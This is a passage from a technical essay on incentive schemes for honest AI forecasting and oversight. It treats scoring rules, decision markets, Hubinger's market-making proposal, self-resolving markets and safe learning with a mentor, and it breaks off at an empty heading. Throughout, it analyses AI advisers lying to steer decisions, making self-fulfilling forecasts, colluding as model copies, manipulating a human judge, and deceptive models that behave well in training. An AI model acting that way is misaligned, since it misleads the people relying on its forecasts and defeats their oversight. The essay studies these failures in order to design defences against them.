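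Wang and Pfeiffer also show how to shift the risk to the adviser. The company buys shares from the adviser for a known sum, paid at the start, and can lose no more than that sum on the forecast. For the honest report in the example, the sum is $860. The adviser would then owe about $169,000 if the company drew B and B caused an incident. The adviser's expected profit is $339 under both arrangements, which differ only in who might face a ruinous bill.

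The designer can avoid the random draw by asking for less information. One alternative, from Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper, is to ask a single adviser which option to take and pay it a share of the resulting profit. If a clean fix is worth $2,000 and the adviser gets 1%, recommending A is worth $16 to it and recommending B is worth $14, so it recommends A. Boeken and colleagues add a way to learn the probability too. If the company knows that the options always differ in value to the adviser by more than some minimum, it can pay an accuracy bonus smaller than that minimum without tempting the adviser to recommend the wrong fix. These payments require the company to measure what a fix is worth, including harm that comes to light after thirty days, and the adviser must bear its share of any loss.

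### Advisers who compete

In the first decision market, the lie worked partly because the adviser traded last. A second adviser with the same knowledge could have moved A back from 0.60 to 0.80 and expected to earn $92 when the company shipped it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, builds such competition into the payment. Two or more advisers each forecast every option. Each adviser receives its own score on the option the company chooses, minus the average score of the others on that option, so the payments add up to zero.

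The company takes the most favourable forecast it has received for each option and chooses the option with the best one. Suppose one adviser is honest and the other understates A at 0.60. The company uses the honest forecast of 0.80 and ships A, and the liar expects to lose $92 to its rival. If the liar instead overstates B at 0.90, the company ships B, and the liar expects to lose $154. Steering the company towards an option whose outcome is easier to forecast doesn't help the liar either, because it raises both advisers' scores equally.

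Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the company chooses the best option, without randomising, and all advisers are honest about that option. They have no reason to lie about the other options, though no strict reason to be accurate. A company that wants accurate forecasts of several options can randomise among those it would be willing to take, so it never has to risk a disastrous one. Hudson also proved that among payment rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve the main result, so a developer is unlikely to get this protection by accident.

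Zero-sum payments also solve the budget problem, because the company pays nothing overall apart from any flat fee for taking part, however able the advisers are. But the proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities, so each expects to earn nothing beyond the fee. A real adviser would take part in the hope of knowing more than the others, and the theorem does not cover that case.

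Hudson's experiments give some evidence on that case in a small artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on an ordinary accuracy score learned to steer the decision towards predictable actions. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. Models trained on a zero-sum score did not learn to steer the decision this way, and zero-sum training reduced the behaviour in models that already had it. One version made two copies of a model give different forecasts by randomly disabling parts of each, and it worked at least as well as a version with identical copies.

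Competition gives less protection if the advisers have a common interest in the decision. Two copies of one model could tell the same lie, and each would score zero, as if both had been honest. Either copy could raise its score by telling the truth, but it might prefer the decision that the lie produces.

### Forecasts that alter the event itself

A forecast can also influence an event without anyone formally choosing between options. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies these *performative predictions*. Let f(p) be the probability the forecaster would assign to the event after publishing the forecast p. An honest forecast is a *fixed point*, where f(p) = p.

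In their example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all honest forecasts. The table shows what the system would expect to earn under the logarithmic rule with b = 1,000, if the price starts at 0.5 and nobody else trades.

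| Forecast of a run | Actual probability after the forecast | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | $20 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | $368 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | $368 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | $441 |

The last forecast pays the most. It is off by about three percentage points, and it makes a run on the bank almost certain. Its payment remains below the $693 ceiling.

With two outcomes, a little calculus shows why honesty fails. Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief p. A forecaster who reports p expects G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p), and the slope of this expression is

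G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p).

The first term is the loss from inaccuracy, which is zero at an honest forecast. The second term is the gain from moving the event towards certainty. This gain is zero only if a small change in the forecast would not influence the event, or if the forecast is the one with the lowest expected score, which is 0.5 under the usual rules. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for randomly generated smooth influences, under mild conditions, the best-paid forecast is almost never honest unless it is a forecast of certainty.

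Setting the slope to zero gives the size of the error, f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p). For the quadratic rule, this is at most half of f′(p). If raising the forecast by ten points moves the true probability by one point, the forecast is off by at most five points. Oesterheld and colleagues extend this bound to any number of outcomes. In their simulations with five outcomes, the average error was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities.

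With two outcomes, a designer can make the error arbitrarily small by using a scoring rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast, but the penalties for misreporting then become extremely uneven. If the true probability can move as much as the forecast does, and the designer wants an error below 0.7 percentage points, a small misreport near 2/3 costs about 130,000 times as much as one near 1/2. If the first cost $693, the second would cost about half a cent. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule this accurate has the same defect, and that with three outcomes no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reports a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events, in a model where the user can also carry out audits.

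A developer who trains the forecaster can instead adjust each forecast as if the world's response to it were already fixed. Repeated adjustments often lead to an honest forecast. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 0.6 settles at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 settles at 0.9. The second case still ends in a probable bank run, but the training did not select that outcome for being predictable. Training on historical data works roughly like this, since the forecasts can't change the past. Hudson warns that a model might still learn to search for high-scoring forecasts and start exploiting its influence once it is in use.

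Another remedy is to ask for a separate forecast under each policy. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. There are few cases if they impose it and many if they do nothing. No single forecast can be right, but a forecast for each policy can be, provided that the forecast affects the disease only through the policy. The officials must then choose a policy, and the forecaster can try to steer that choice, which is the same problem that decision markets have. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail here too.

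They also propose correcting the score itself. Under the simplest quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports p when the true probability is q has an expected penalty of (q − p)² + q(1 − q). The second term is noise that the forecaster can't avoid, so the forecaster prefers options with predictable outcomes. A designer who can estimate this noise from repeated outcomes can refund it, which leaves only the penalty for being wrong. The estimate needs at least two outcomes for every option tried, so the method suits routine decisions the company makes many times on the same forecast.

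### Advisers with something else at stake

The advisers discussed so far care only about their scores. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) considers a weather forecaster who advises a mayor on whether to hold a ceremony in the park, and who gets a small kickback if the mayor rents a banquet hall instead. The forecaster will exaggerate the chance of rain unless the scoring rule makes exaggeration cost more than the kickback is worth.

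Suppose the payments company ships a change if the adviser's forecast is at least 0.90, and the adviser's vendor, which also wrote the change, earns $5,000 if it ships. The table shows the expected cost to the adviser of reporting 0.90 instead of its real belief when b = 1,000.

| Adviser's real belief | Cost of the lie, logarithmic rule | Cost of the lie, quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | $12 | $5 |
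| 0.50 | $511 | $320 |
| 0.10 | $1,758 | $1,280 |

The vendor profits from the lie in every row. Near the threshold, an outside interest of $13 would be enough.

Any rule that caps payments in both directions limits how large an outside interest it can overcome. If the rule never pays the adviser more than R and never charges it more than M, honesty can earn the adviser at most R + M more than lying. Under the quadratic rule with an opening price of 0.5, the adviser can gain at most $500 and lose at most $1,500, so any outside interest above $2,000 outweighs the incentive to be honest.

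The company can strengthen the incentive by raising b, but its maximum loss rises in proportion. Under the logarithmic rule, b would have to be about 9,800 to stop the vendor from turning 0.50 into 0.90, and the company could then pay up to $6,800. To stop the vendor from turning 0.85 into 0.90, b would have to be about 409,000, and the company could pay up to $283,000.

Boutilier proposes cancelling the outside interest with compensation. If the vendor gains $5,000 when the change ships, the company pays it $5,000 when the change doesn't ship. An ordinary scoring rule then works when added to this compensation. The company has to know the size of the interest, though, and its maximum payment rises by $5,000. The compensation could also encourage vendors to submit changes they expect the company to reject.

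If the company knows the adviser's interest only roughly, Boutilier proves limits on how inaccurately the adviser will report its forecast and how much worse the decision can be as a result. Under the quadratic rule, a lie that moves the forecast by δ costs the adviser 2bδ² on average, so an adviser with a remaining interest of k never gains by moving it more than √(k/2b). With b = 1,000, an overlooked interest of $20 can shift the forecast by up to ten percentage points. The designer can reduce this shift by making the rule steeper near the forecasts at which the company's decision changes, because small lies matter most there.

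In principle, unlimited penalties would let a designer cap its own payments and still outweigh any outside interest. The logarithmic rule has unlimited penalties, but they grow very slowly as a forecast approaches certainty. Even if the company shipped only at 0.999999 or above, an adviser whose real belief was 0.50 would expect to lose only $6,200 by lying. That would deter the vendor, but almost no honest forecast would be high enough for the company to ship.

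A direct fine for every approved change that causes an incident is more practical. An adviser who believes a change is 85% likely to be safe has a 15% chance of paying the fine, so it must exceed $33,300 to outweigh the $5,000. Honest advisers also face the fine. One who is 99% sure a change is safe would need a fee of about $333 to break even on an approval, compared with the original $10. The most the company could owe for 100 approvals would then rise from $1,000 to $33,300.

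Limited liability also caps the fine at what the vendor can pay or has deposited. If the outside interest is the $5 million a criminal might make from stolen customer records, the fine for an adviser who assigns a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed $33 million, and few vendors would deposit that much for the right to approve a software change.

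## Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Some of the payments company's most important questions never produce an outcome that could settle a scoring rule or a market. For example, if it has to decide whether replacing its main database would be worth the cost, it will never see how the option it rejects would have turned out.

The company could ask one of its engineers, the reviewer, to hear the adviser's case and give a final opinion, then treat that opinion as the outcome. With a suitable payment rule, the company's losses are still limited. But the adviser now earns money by predicting or persuading the reviewer, and it can do both while being wrong about the database.

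### Paying for changes of mind

In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace considers a buyer who has a yes-or-no question and doesn't trust the expert who knows the evidence. The buyer can check whether a piece of evidence is genuine, but not whether the expert is withholding more. Grace proposes paying the expert a fee every time the buyer changes sides within a set period. An expert who stops while holding evidence that would change the buyer's mind again forgoes a fee. If the expert wants only money, the buyer therefore ends up with the conclusion that all the expert's evidence supports, perhaps without seeing all of it.

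The buyer could cheat by accepting the evidence privately and refusing to admit it. Grace suggests tying the stated opinion to an action, so that the company replaces the database if the reviewer says it should when the period ends. The fees must also outweigh anything the expert could gain by misleading the buyer.

According to Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), Christiano considered and rejected this scheme because an adviser who plans ahead would split its information into arbitrarily small pieces. Suppose the fee is $100 and the adviser knows forty facts, twenty on each side. By alternating between the sides, it might change the reviewer's mind forty times and collect $4,000, whereas presenting all forty facts at once would earn at most $100.

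One possible fix is to pay for the size of each change, so that small pieces of evidence earn small fees. Suppose the company pays $1,000 times the size of the change in the reviewer's probability. The reviewer starts at 0.5, reasons perfectly, and will be certain after seeing all the evidence. The adviser divides its evidence into pieces, each equally likely to move the probability up or down by a fixed amount.

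| Movement from each piece | Average number of pieces until certainty | Average total payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | $500 |
| 0.05 | 100 | $5,000 |
| 0.005 | 10,000 | $50,000 |

The reviewer ends up equally certain in every row, and the adviser never lies. Making each movement ten times smaller makes the payment ten times larger, so the payment has no upper limit. Paying for the square of each movement would fix this example, because the average total would be $250 in every row. But an adviser that knows all the evidence beforehand could order it to move the reviewer from 0.1 to 0.9 and back repeatedly, earning $640 each way until the evidence ran out.

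### A capped payment for persuasion

A market scoring rule removes this fault. The adviser posts forecasts of the reviewer's final opinion, and the company pays for each revision once that opinion is known. If the reviewer's final probability of "yes" is h, changing the forecast from p to p′ earns

b[h ln(p′/p) + (1 − h) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))].

The intermediate forecasts cancel in the total, as the market maker's prices did, so the adviser earns nothing extra by swinging the reviewer back and forth. With b = 1,000 and an opening forecast of 0.5, the adviser can earn at most $368 if the reviewer ends at 0.9 or 0.1, and $637 at 0.99 or 0.01. The maximum is $693, which the adviser can earn only if the reviewer ends completely certain.

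The rule therefore pays the adviser to make the reviewer certain of an answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose the full evidence would leave the reviewer at 0.7, while a selection of the evidence against replacement would leave the reviewer at 0.01. The adviser earns $82 by showing everything and $637 by misleading the reviewer. Under Grace's scheme, it would have earned another fee by revealing the rest of the evidence. The capped rule removes that incentive because it pays only for the net result.

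Competition can restore the incentive to be honest. A rival that holds the missing evidence can earn $2,616 by showing it to the reviewer and moving the forecast from 0.01 to 0.7, and the misleading adviser then loses $2,533. The prospect of that loss may keep advisers honest, but only if somebody else has the evidence and the reviewer finds it convincing.

### Hubinger's training procedure

Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposes training AI systems through a contest of this kind. It involves a person and two models. The *predictor* forecasts what the person will think at the end, and the *persuader* looks for arguments that change the forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure has five steps:

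1. The predictor gives the probability that the person will finally answer yes.
2. The persuader, which can query the predictor, writes an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible in either direction.
3. The predictor takes the argument into account and makes a new forecast.
4. The models repeat this until the forecasts stop changing.
5. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

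The predictor's reward depends on how well each forecast matches the person's final answer. The persuader's reward for each argument is the distance that argument moves the forecast. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the persuader. Hubinger also describes a version for open-ended questions, in which the predictor forecasts the text of the person's answer.

The persuader's reward is modeled on a trader who can influence the event it bets on. Suppose a "yes" share costs $0.80, and the trader has an argument that would lower the probability to 0.60. A "no" share costs $0.20 and would then be worth $0.40, so the trader would double its money. An argument that raised the probability to 0.90 would earn 12.5% on "yes" shares. Since both arguments are profitable, the price settles only when no available argument would move it. If training succeeds, the predictor's first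 forecast already reflects all the arguments. In the database example, that forecast would be the reviewer's eventual 0.7.

Hubinger adds a form of cross-examination to discourage lies. Each argument comes with a saved copy of the persuader that wrote it, and later versions of the persuader can question and inspect that copy. Exposing an earlier lie moves the forecast back, so the version that exposes it earns a large reward. Once the predictor learns to expect the exposure, lying no longer moves its forecast. This works only for lies that later versions can detect.

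### Looking one step ahead

The persuader's total reward has no upper limit, because it depends on the size of each movement. This costs the developer no money, since the reward consists of points, but the persuader still has an incentive to release information in small pieces. Hubinger therefore requires the persuader to be *myopic*, meaning that it maximises the reward for its current argument and ignores later ones. A myopic persuader does best by presenting together all the information that pushes in one direction.

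Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage over *debate*, an earlier proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. A debater also has to be myopic in some sense, because if it cared about more than the current debate, it might behave well during training so that it could misbehave after deployment. To rule this out, an overseer would have to check whether the debater plans beyond the end of the debate. With market making, the overseer would only have to check whether the persuader plans across steps at all, which Hubinger expects to be much easier.

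Rewarding each step separately gives a model no incentive to plan ahead, but the model might still do so. Hubinger proposes that the person inspect both models for signs of planning, with the predictor's help, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work. The predictor needs inspection too because it is the model people will use. If it chose forecasts for their effects, it could choose self-fulfilling ones, as in the bank run example.

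### Stable opinions that are wrong

An opinion that no further argument would change may still be false. Hubinger accepts that some incorrect arguments might convince a person more than any correct one, even after the person has heard every counterargument. Debate has the same problem, though Hubinger tentatively thinks market making probably does better because it considers every potentially convincing position instead of two. A commenter on the post describes a more extreme failure, in which the persuader's opening message manipulates the person into giving a certain answer and reading nothing further. The predictor's forecasts of that answer would then be both stable and accurate.

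Another commenter argues that market making can handle fewer questions than debate. Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024. In a debate, one side states the total and the sums of both halves, and the other side picks the half it disputes. After ten rounds, they disagree about one number, which the person can check. In market making, the person has to work out the total from the arguments, which takes 1,023 additions. The commenter compares market making to NP, the class of problems whose solutions have short proofs, and debate to PSPACE, which is believed to be much larger.

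Hubinger replies that arguments could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. The person would accept that a one-number list sums to that number, and that a longer list sums to the total of the predictor's answers for its two halves. If the predictor is right about all shorter lists, any error on the current list gives the persuader a winning argument, so the predictor has to be right about this list too. By induction, it is right about every list, and the person checks only one addition. Hubinger concludes that market making could in principle settle any question a computer can decide.

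The proof needs every argument to lead to a smaller question. Otherwise, the commenter points out, the persuader could justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify that belief by citing "8 − 5 = 2". Which questions are smaller is clear in arithmetic but may not be in a dispute about replacing a database. The induction also assumes that the predictor has already mastered the small cases. If it is right about each single number 99% of the time, independently, its chance of being right about all 1,024 is about 0.003%. A correct total would then usually conflict with the predictor's answers for the halves, and training might penalise it.

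The forecasts also might never settle. In the commenter's example, a person wants to know how many coins in a large set came up heads, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. Each coin the persuader reveals moves the person's estimate by half a head. If the persuader always revealed every coin, the predictor could give the true total from the start, and the persuader would get no reward. The persuader does better by revealing a few coins at random, because the predictor can't know which ones the person will see. Hubinger answers that a persuader which randomises to stay unpredictable is considering its effect on the predictor's past forecasts, and so isn't myopic in the required sense. The commenter still doubts that training would converge on the truth, but expects that convergence can be proved for debate, which is a zero-sum game.

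A question may also take a person longer to think through than any question in training. One commenter asks how the method would have helped an educated person in 1690 decide whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people still disagree about. Hubinger says the predictor's behaviour would depend on how neural networks generalise, and guesses that scaled-up versions of the methods then in use would produce a deceptive model.

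### An experiment with language models

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a reduced version of the procedure by prompting two copies of the same language model, without any further training. One copy, the market maker, gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The other, the trader, wrote a one-sentence argument to move the probability as far as possible, and was told not to make up information. The market maker then answered again. The exchange stopped after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. No person took part, so the market maker was both predictor and judge.

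The researchers compared the accuracy of the market maker's last answer with that of its first. They tested five OpenAI models (three versions of GPT-4.1 and two of gpt-oss), seven Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. The five question sets were TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; Scruples, which contains everyday moral dilemmas; CommonsenseQA 2.0, which tests general knowledge; and two parts of the ETHICS collection, which cover moral common sense and justice. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

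| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS common sense | ETHICS justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

The paper prints −1.00 for the OpenAI models on justice, but that average leaves out GPT-4.1 nano, which gained 2.5 points.

Results varied widely around the averages. Qwen3 14B gained 20 points on justice, and Llama 70B gained 17 on TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and task, by at most 3.5 points. The gains were generally largest for mid-sized models. Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models can't use the arguments well, while the largest are already accurate or too confident to revise their answers. The larger gpt-oss model lost accuracy on four of the five tasks.

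These results are modest evidence that showing a model objections can improve its answers. Some of the gain might come from answering again, which Gho and colleagues could have tested by having the model answer repeatedly without a trader. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but they give no table for that comparison and note that debate sometimes produced larger relative gains.

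The experiment provides little evidence about a designer facing a more capable agent. The same model played both roles, every question had a known yes-or-no answer, and Gho and colleagues assumed that both sides took part in good faith. They acknowledge that the trader's incentive could lead to deceptive arguments and that they did not test how well the method resists them. A closer test would pair a weak judge with a much stronger persuader and measure how often the settled opinion was false.

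### Markets settled by a later forecaster

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the judge with another forecaster. Advisers arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and each report a probability once. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, a "yes" share pays r dollars, where r is the last forecast, instead of $1 or nothing. The last k advisers receive a flat fee, because too few others came after them to test their forecasts fairly.

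The market otherwise works like the logarithmic market maker and keeps its limit on losses. With b = 1,000, an opening price of 0.5, k = 3 and a fee of $20, the company pays at most $693 plus $60 in fees. The same final forecast must settle all the shares. If the company instead compared each adviser's forecast with the one k places later, the intermediate terms would no longer cancel and its loss would be unlimited.

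Each adviser needs enough successors because it can mislead the later advisers who will judge it. Suppose the current forecast is a 0.90 probability that replacing the database is worthwhile, and each adviser has an independent piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. An adviser whose evidence favours replacement should report 0.955. It could instead pretend that its evidence points the other way and report 0.794. If later advisers believe it, they will lower their own forecasts too, and the company will pay the liar for a large correction.

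| Advisers who report afterwards | Expected payment for honesty | Expected payment for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $34 |
| 3 | $20 | $8 |
| 10 | $20 | −$44 |

Accumulating evidence outweighs the lie. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that with enough successors, honesty is strictly the best policy for an adviser who expects the others to be honest. The number needed grows slowly, because each successor lowers the limit on an adviser's influence by at least a fixed percentage.

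The proof assumes that the advisers are perfectly rational, care only about expected money, and agree on how likely each piece of evidence is under either answer. Different evidence must lead to different forecasts, so that later advisers can work out what earlier ones saw. The advisers' evidence must be independent given the true answer, and each piece must be informative but not close to conclusive.

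Independence is the hardest of these conditions to satisfy with AI advisers. Ten copies of one model that have read the same documents may provide little more evidence than one copy, and with only one successor, the lie in the table earns a higher reward than the truth. If the copies share a mistake, the last forecast will confirm it.

There are other equilibria besides the honest one. If all the advisers repeat the opening forecast, they earn nothing, so they have little reason to do that. But if they all swap the meanings of "yes" and "no", they earn as much as honest advisers would, and the company gets the opposite of the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this swap implausible, which seems fair if the advisers are strangers, but less so if they are copies of a model that can coordinate.

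There is little evidence from real markets. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. Because the replications took so long, the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The traders had expected to be paid by outcome when they made their forecasts, so their accuracy doesn't show that a market settled by its own prices would work. The review argues that such a market resembles a bubble, because the price isn't tied to any underlying value. Srinivasan and colleagues propose a design that gives forecasters a better reason to be honest, but they say it needs empirical tests.

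They also suggest that a designer with k trusted forecasters could put them at the end of the market. The company could use its own engineers for this, and their presence would stop the AI advisers from agreeing on a false answer. But the engineers would have to understand the evidence well enough to correct a misleading forecast, and the company hired the advisers because its engineers could not judge such questions on their own.

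## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A regret bound allows a learner to make mistakes as long as they become rarer. The learner improves by trying different choices and seeing the results, which works only if it can recover from the bad ones. A company can't undo a leak of its customers' records, for example. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes in some form that mistakes are recoverable. Ordinary regret ignores how a mistake affects later situations. In reinforcement learning, actions change what happens next, but the theory usually assumes that no action has irreversible effects or that the environment resets from time to time.

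### When survival chances multiply

Suppose each software change has a 0.1% chance of ruining the payments company. The average loss per change is only a thousandth of the company, but the company must survive every change to stay in business. Its chance of surviving 1,000 changes is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. Its chance of surviving 10,000 changes, about 100 weeks of work, is 1 in 22,000. For a 99% chance of surviving that long, the risk per change would have to be about one in a million.

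Low regret doesn't prevent irreversible mistakes. With ten advisers, multiplicative weights makes at most about 107 more mistakes than the best adviser in 10,000 decisions. If each extra mistake has a 1% chance of ruining the company, the company has a 34% chance of surviving all 107. Over a million decisions, the bound is 1,073 extra mistakes. That is a tenth as many per decision, but the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 48,000.

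### Learning with a mentor

Plaut and colleagues propose a different objective. In each round t, the learner sees a situation xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks a *mentor*, who demonstrates what to do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If the mentor would take the action π(x) in situation x, the learner's regret is

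Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

The aim is for total regret, not just the average per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows. Suppose the mentor runs a one-in-a-million risk of disaster on each change and the learner runs a risk of one in 10,000. Their average payoffs differ by less than 0.0001. But over 10,000 changes, the mentor has a 99% chance of avoiding disaster and the learner has a 37% chance, so the regret is 0.62.

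The learner never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and it should need them less and less often. To apply an answer to a new situation, it relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*. Each situation is a point in a space with n dimensions, and there is a number L such that, for any two situations x and x′,

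|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If the mentor shipped a very similar change last week, shipping this one is almost as safe as doing whatever the mentor would do now.

### Why occasional questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with local generalisation, a learner that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds has worst-case regret that approaches 1 as T grows. This means that in some problems the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid, even if the learner knows L and the full list of situations in advance.

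The proof places the situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which rises from zero at the edges of the section to a peak in the middle. The safe action varies unpredictably from section to section, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

Suppose there are a million rounds and 20,000 sections, L is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. In at least 19,000 sections the learner never asks a question, so it can only guess there, and it will be wrong about 475,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 80,000 risk of catastrophe, but together they leave the learner a 0.3% chance of avoiding one.

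The number of sections has to suit the number of questions. With a million sections, one per round, each mistake would carry so little risk that a learner who was always wrong would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

### When to ask

The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is learnable in the ordinary sense. It is enough for the class to have a finite *Littlestone dimension* d, which means that a learner who saw the mentor's action after every round could make at most d wrong predictions, even if an opponent chose the situations. Cut-off rules such as "ship every change with a risk score below z" fail this condition, because the opponent can keep choosing scores closer and closer to the cut-off. They do have a finite *VC dimension*, which limits how many situations the class can label in every possible way. This is also enough,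 but only if the opponent can't concentrate the situations too narrowly.

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm combines multiplicative weights with a rule for asking. In simplified form, each round goes as follows:

1. With a small probability, the learner asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate policy according to the weights and sees which action that policy proposes.
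3. It searches a record of earlier answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took the same action.
4. If that situation is further away than a set distance, the learner asks the mentor, copies the answer and adds it to the record. If not, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's policy, and the distance rule limits the risk each time it does. For a longer run, the designer sets a shorter distance. With n = 1 and all unknown constants set to 1, the bounds for a million rounds allow about 100 mistakes with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 each, or 1% in total. The learner asks in about 10% of rounds. For a billion rounds, the bounds allow 1,000 mistakes, but the total risk falls to 0.1% and the learner asks in about 3% of rounds. The total risk and the share of rounds with questions both approach zero as the run gets longer.

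### Environments without a reset

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may not accomplish much. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a learner that must also earn reward, in an environment where its actions permanently affect which states it can reach.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One of two actions leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). The learner has no way to tell which is which, so either choice could be ruinous. Some earlier definitions of regret would count a learner in Hell as successful, because all actions there are equally good. The new definition runs the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting point and compares their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner doesn't, the learner's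 regret is almost as large as T.

The first step of the proof modifies an ordinary learning algorithm, designed to receive feedback in every round, so that it requests it at random in about k of T rounds. This multiplies the algorithm's regret bound by at most T/k. The second step adds the distance rule, which makes the total risk of catastrophe approach zero.

The third step shows that an algorithm with this protection also earns nearly as much as the mentor, without any further change. The learner can fall short by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches or by reaching worse states. Because it never sees payoffs, its safety guarantee holds for every suitable payoff function, including those that measure the chance of ending up in worse states than the mentor. If the guarantee limits the total damage to R, worse actions reduce the total payoff by at most R, and worse states reduce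 it by at most TR, since no round is worth more than 1. The total shortfall is therefore at most (T + 1)R, and the average shortfall per round approaches zero as R does.

The average shortfall and the share of rounds in which the learner asks both scale with T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table omits logarithmic factors and uses 1 for the unknown constants.

| Dimensions needed to describe a situation (n) | Share of questions over 10,000 rounds | Over a million rounds | Rounds until the share is 1% |
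|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10^8 |
| 3 | 32% | 18% | 10^16 |
| 10 | 66% | 53% | 10^44 |

Describing a software change would surely take more than ten dimensions, so at this rate the company's learner would ask about most changes for as long as the company existed. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when n is large, their bounds are barely better than asking every time, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting the learner with a set of the mentor's past decisions, so it doesn't have to explore the whole space by asking.

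The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. That is hard to achieve for software, where changing one character can make a harmless edit ruinous. Plaut and colleagues consider a similar case in medicine. If the risk of cancer jumped for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, a good description would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart, despite their similar size. The learner needs to recognise that the 3.1 mm spot is unfamiliar, though it doesn't need the description itself. Current detectors of unfamiliar inputs are far from perfect, and if one misses such an input, the harm from a mistake is no longer limited.

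### Judges and safe mentors

In Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), a judge can examine any record of observations and actions, real or invented, and decide whether the learner made a catastrophically bad decision. The judge can help only before the learner starts work. After that, there is no time to consult it, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

With unlimited access to the judge, training is simple in principle. Before each real episode, the developer runs the learner in every possible environment. Whenever the judge finds a catastrophe, the developer adds that record to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts again. This process eventually ends if the learner is competent, but the number of sequences to check grows exponentially with the length of the episode. An episode with 20 steps and ten possible observations at each has 10^20 sequences. Christiano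 therefore considers replacing the search with a second AI system that tries to construct situations in which the learner fails. This method, a form of *adversarial training*, protects the learner only if the second system can find every failure that could occur in the real world, and Christiano doesn't think it can work on its own.

The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post calls this a strong assumption. If the judge looks only at outcomes, the environment could produce a disaster regardless of what the learner did. So either the judge has to consider whether the learner knew its decision was dangerous, or the model has to restrict what the environment can do.

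Vanessa Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* (2019) lets the learner hand decisions to a mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy's method assumes a finite number of states and a finite number of hypotheses about the environment, and the learner updates a probability for each hypothesis. These assumptions allow the learner to do better than its mentor. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the learner's average reward approaches the best possible as it gives more weight to the distant future. An engineer who always makes safe choices but finds the best one only 1% of the time would be a good enough mentor. Plaut and colleagues' own theorems guarantee only that the learner matches that engineer.

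### A mentor who knows less than the learner

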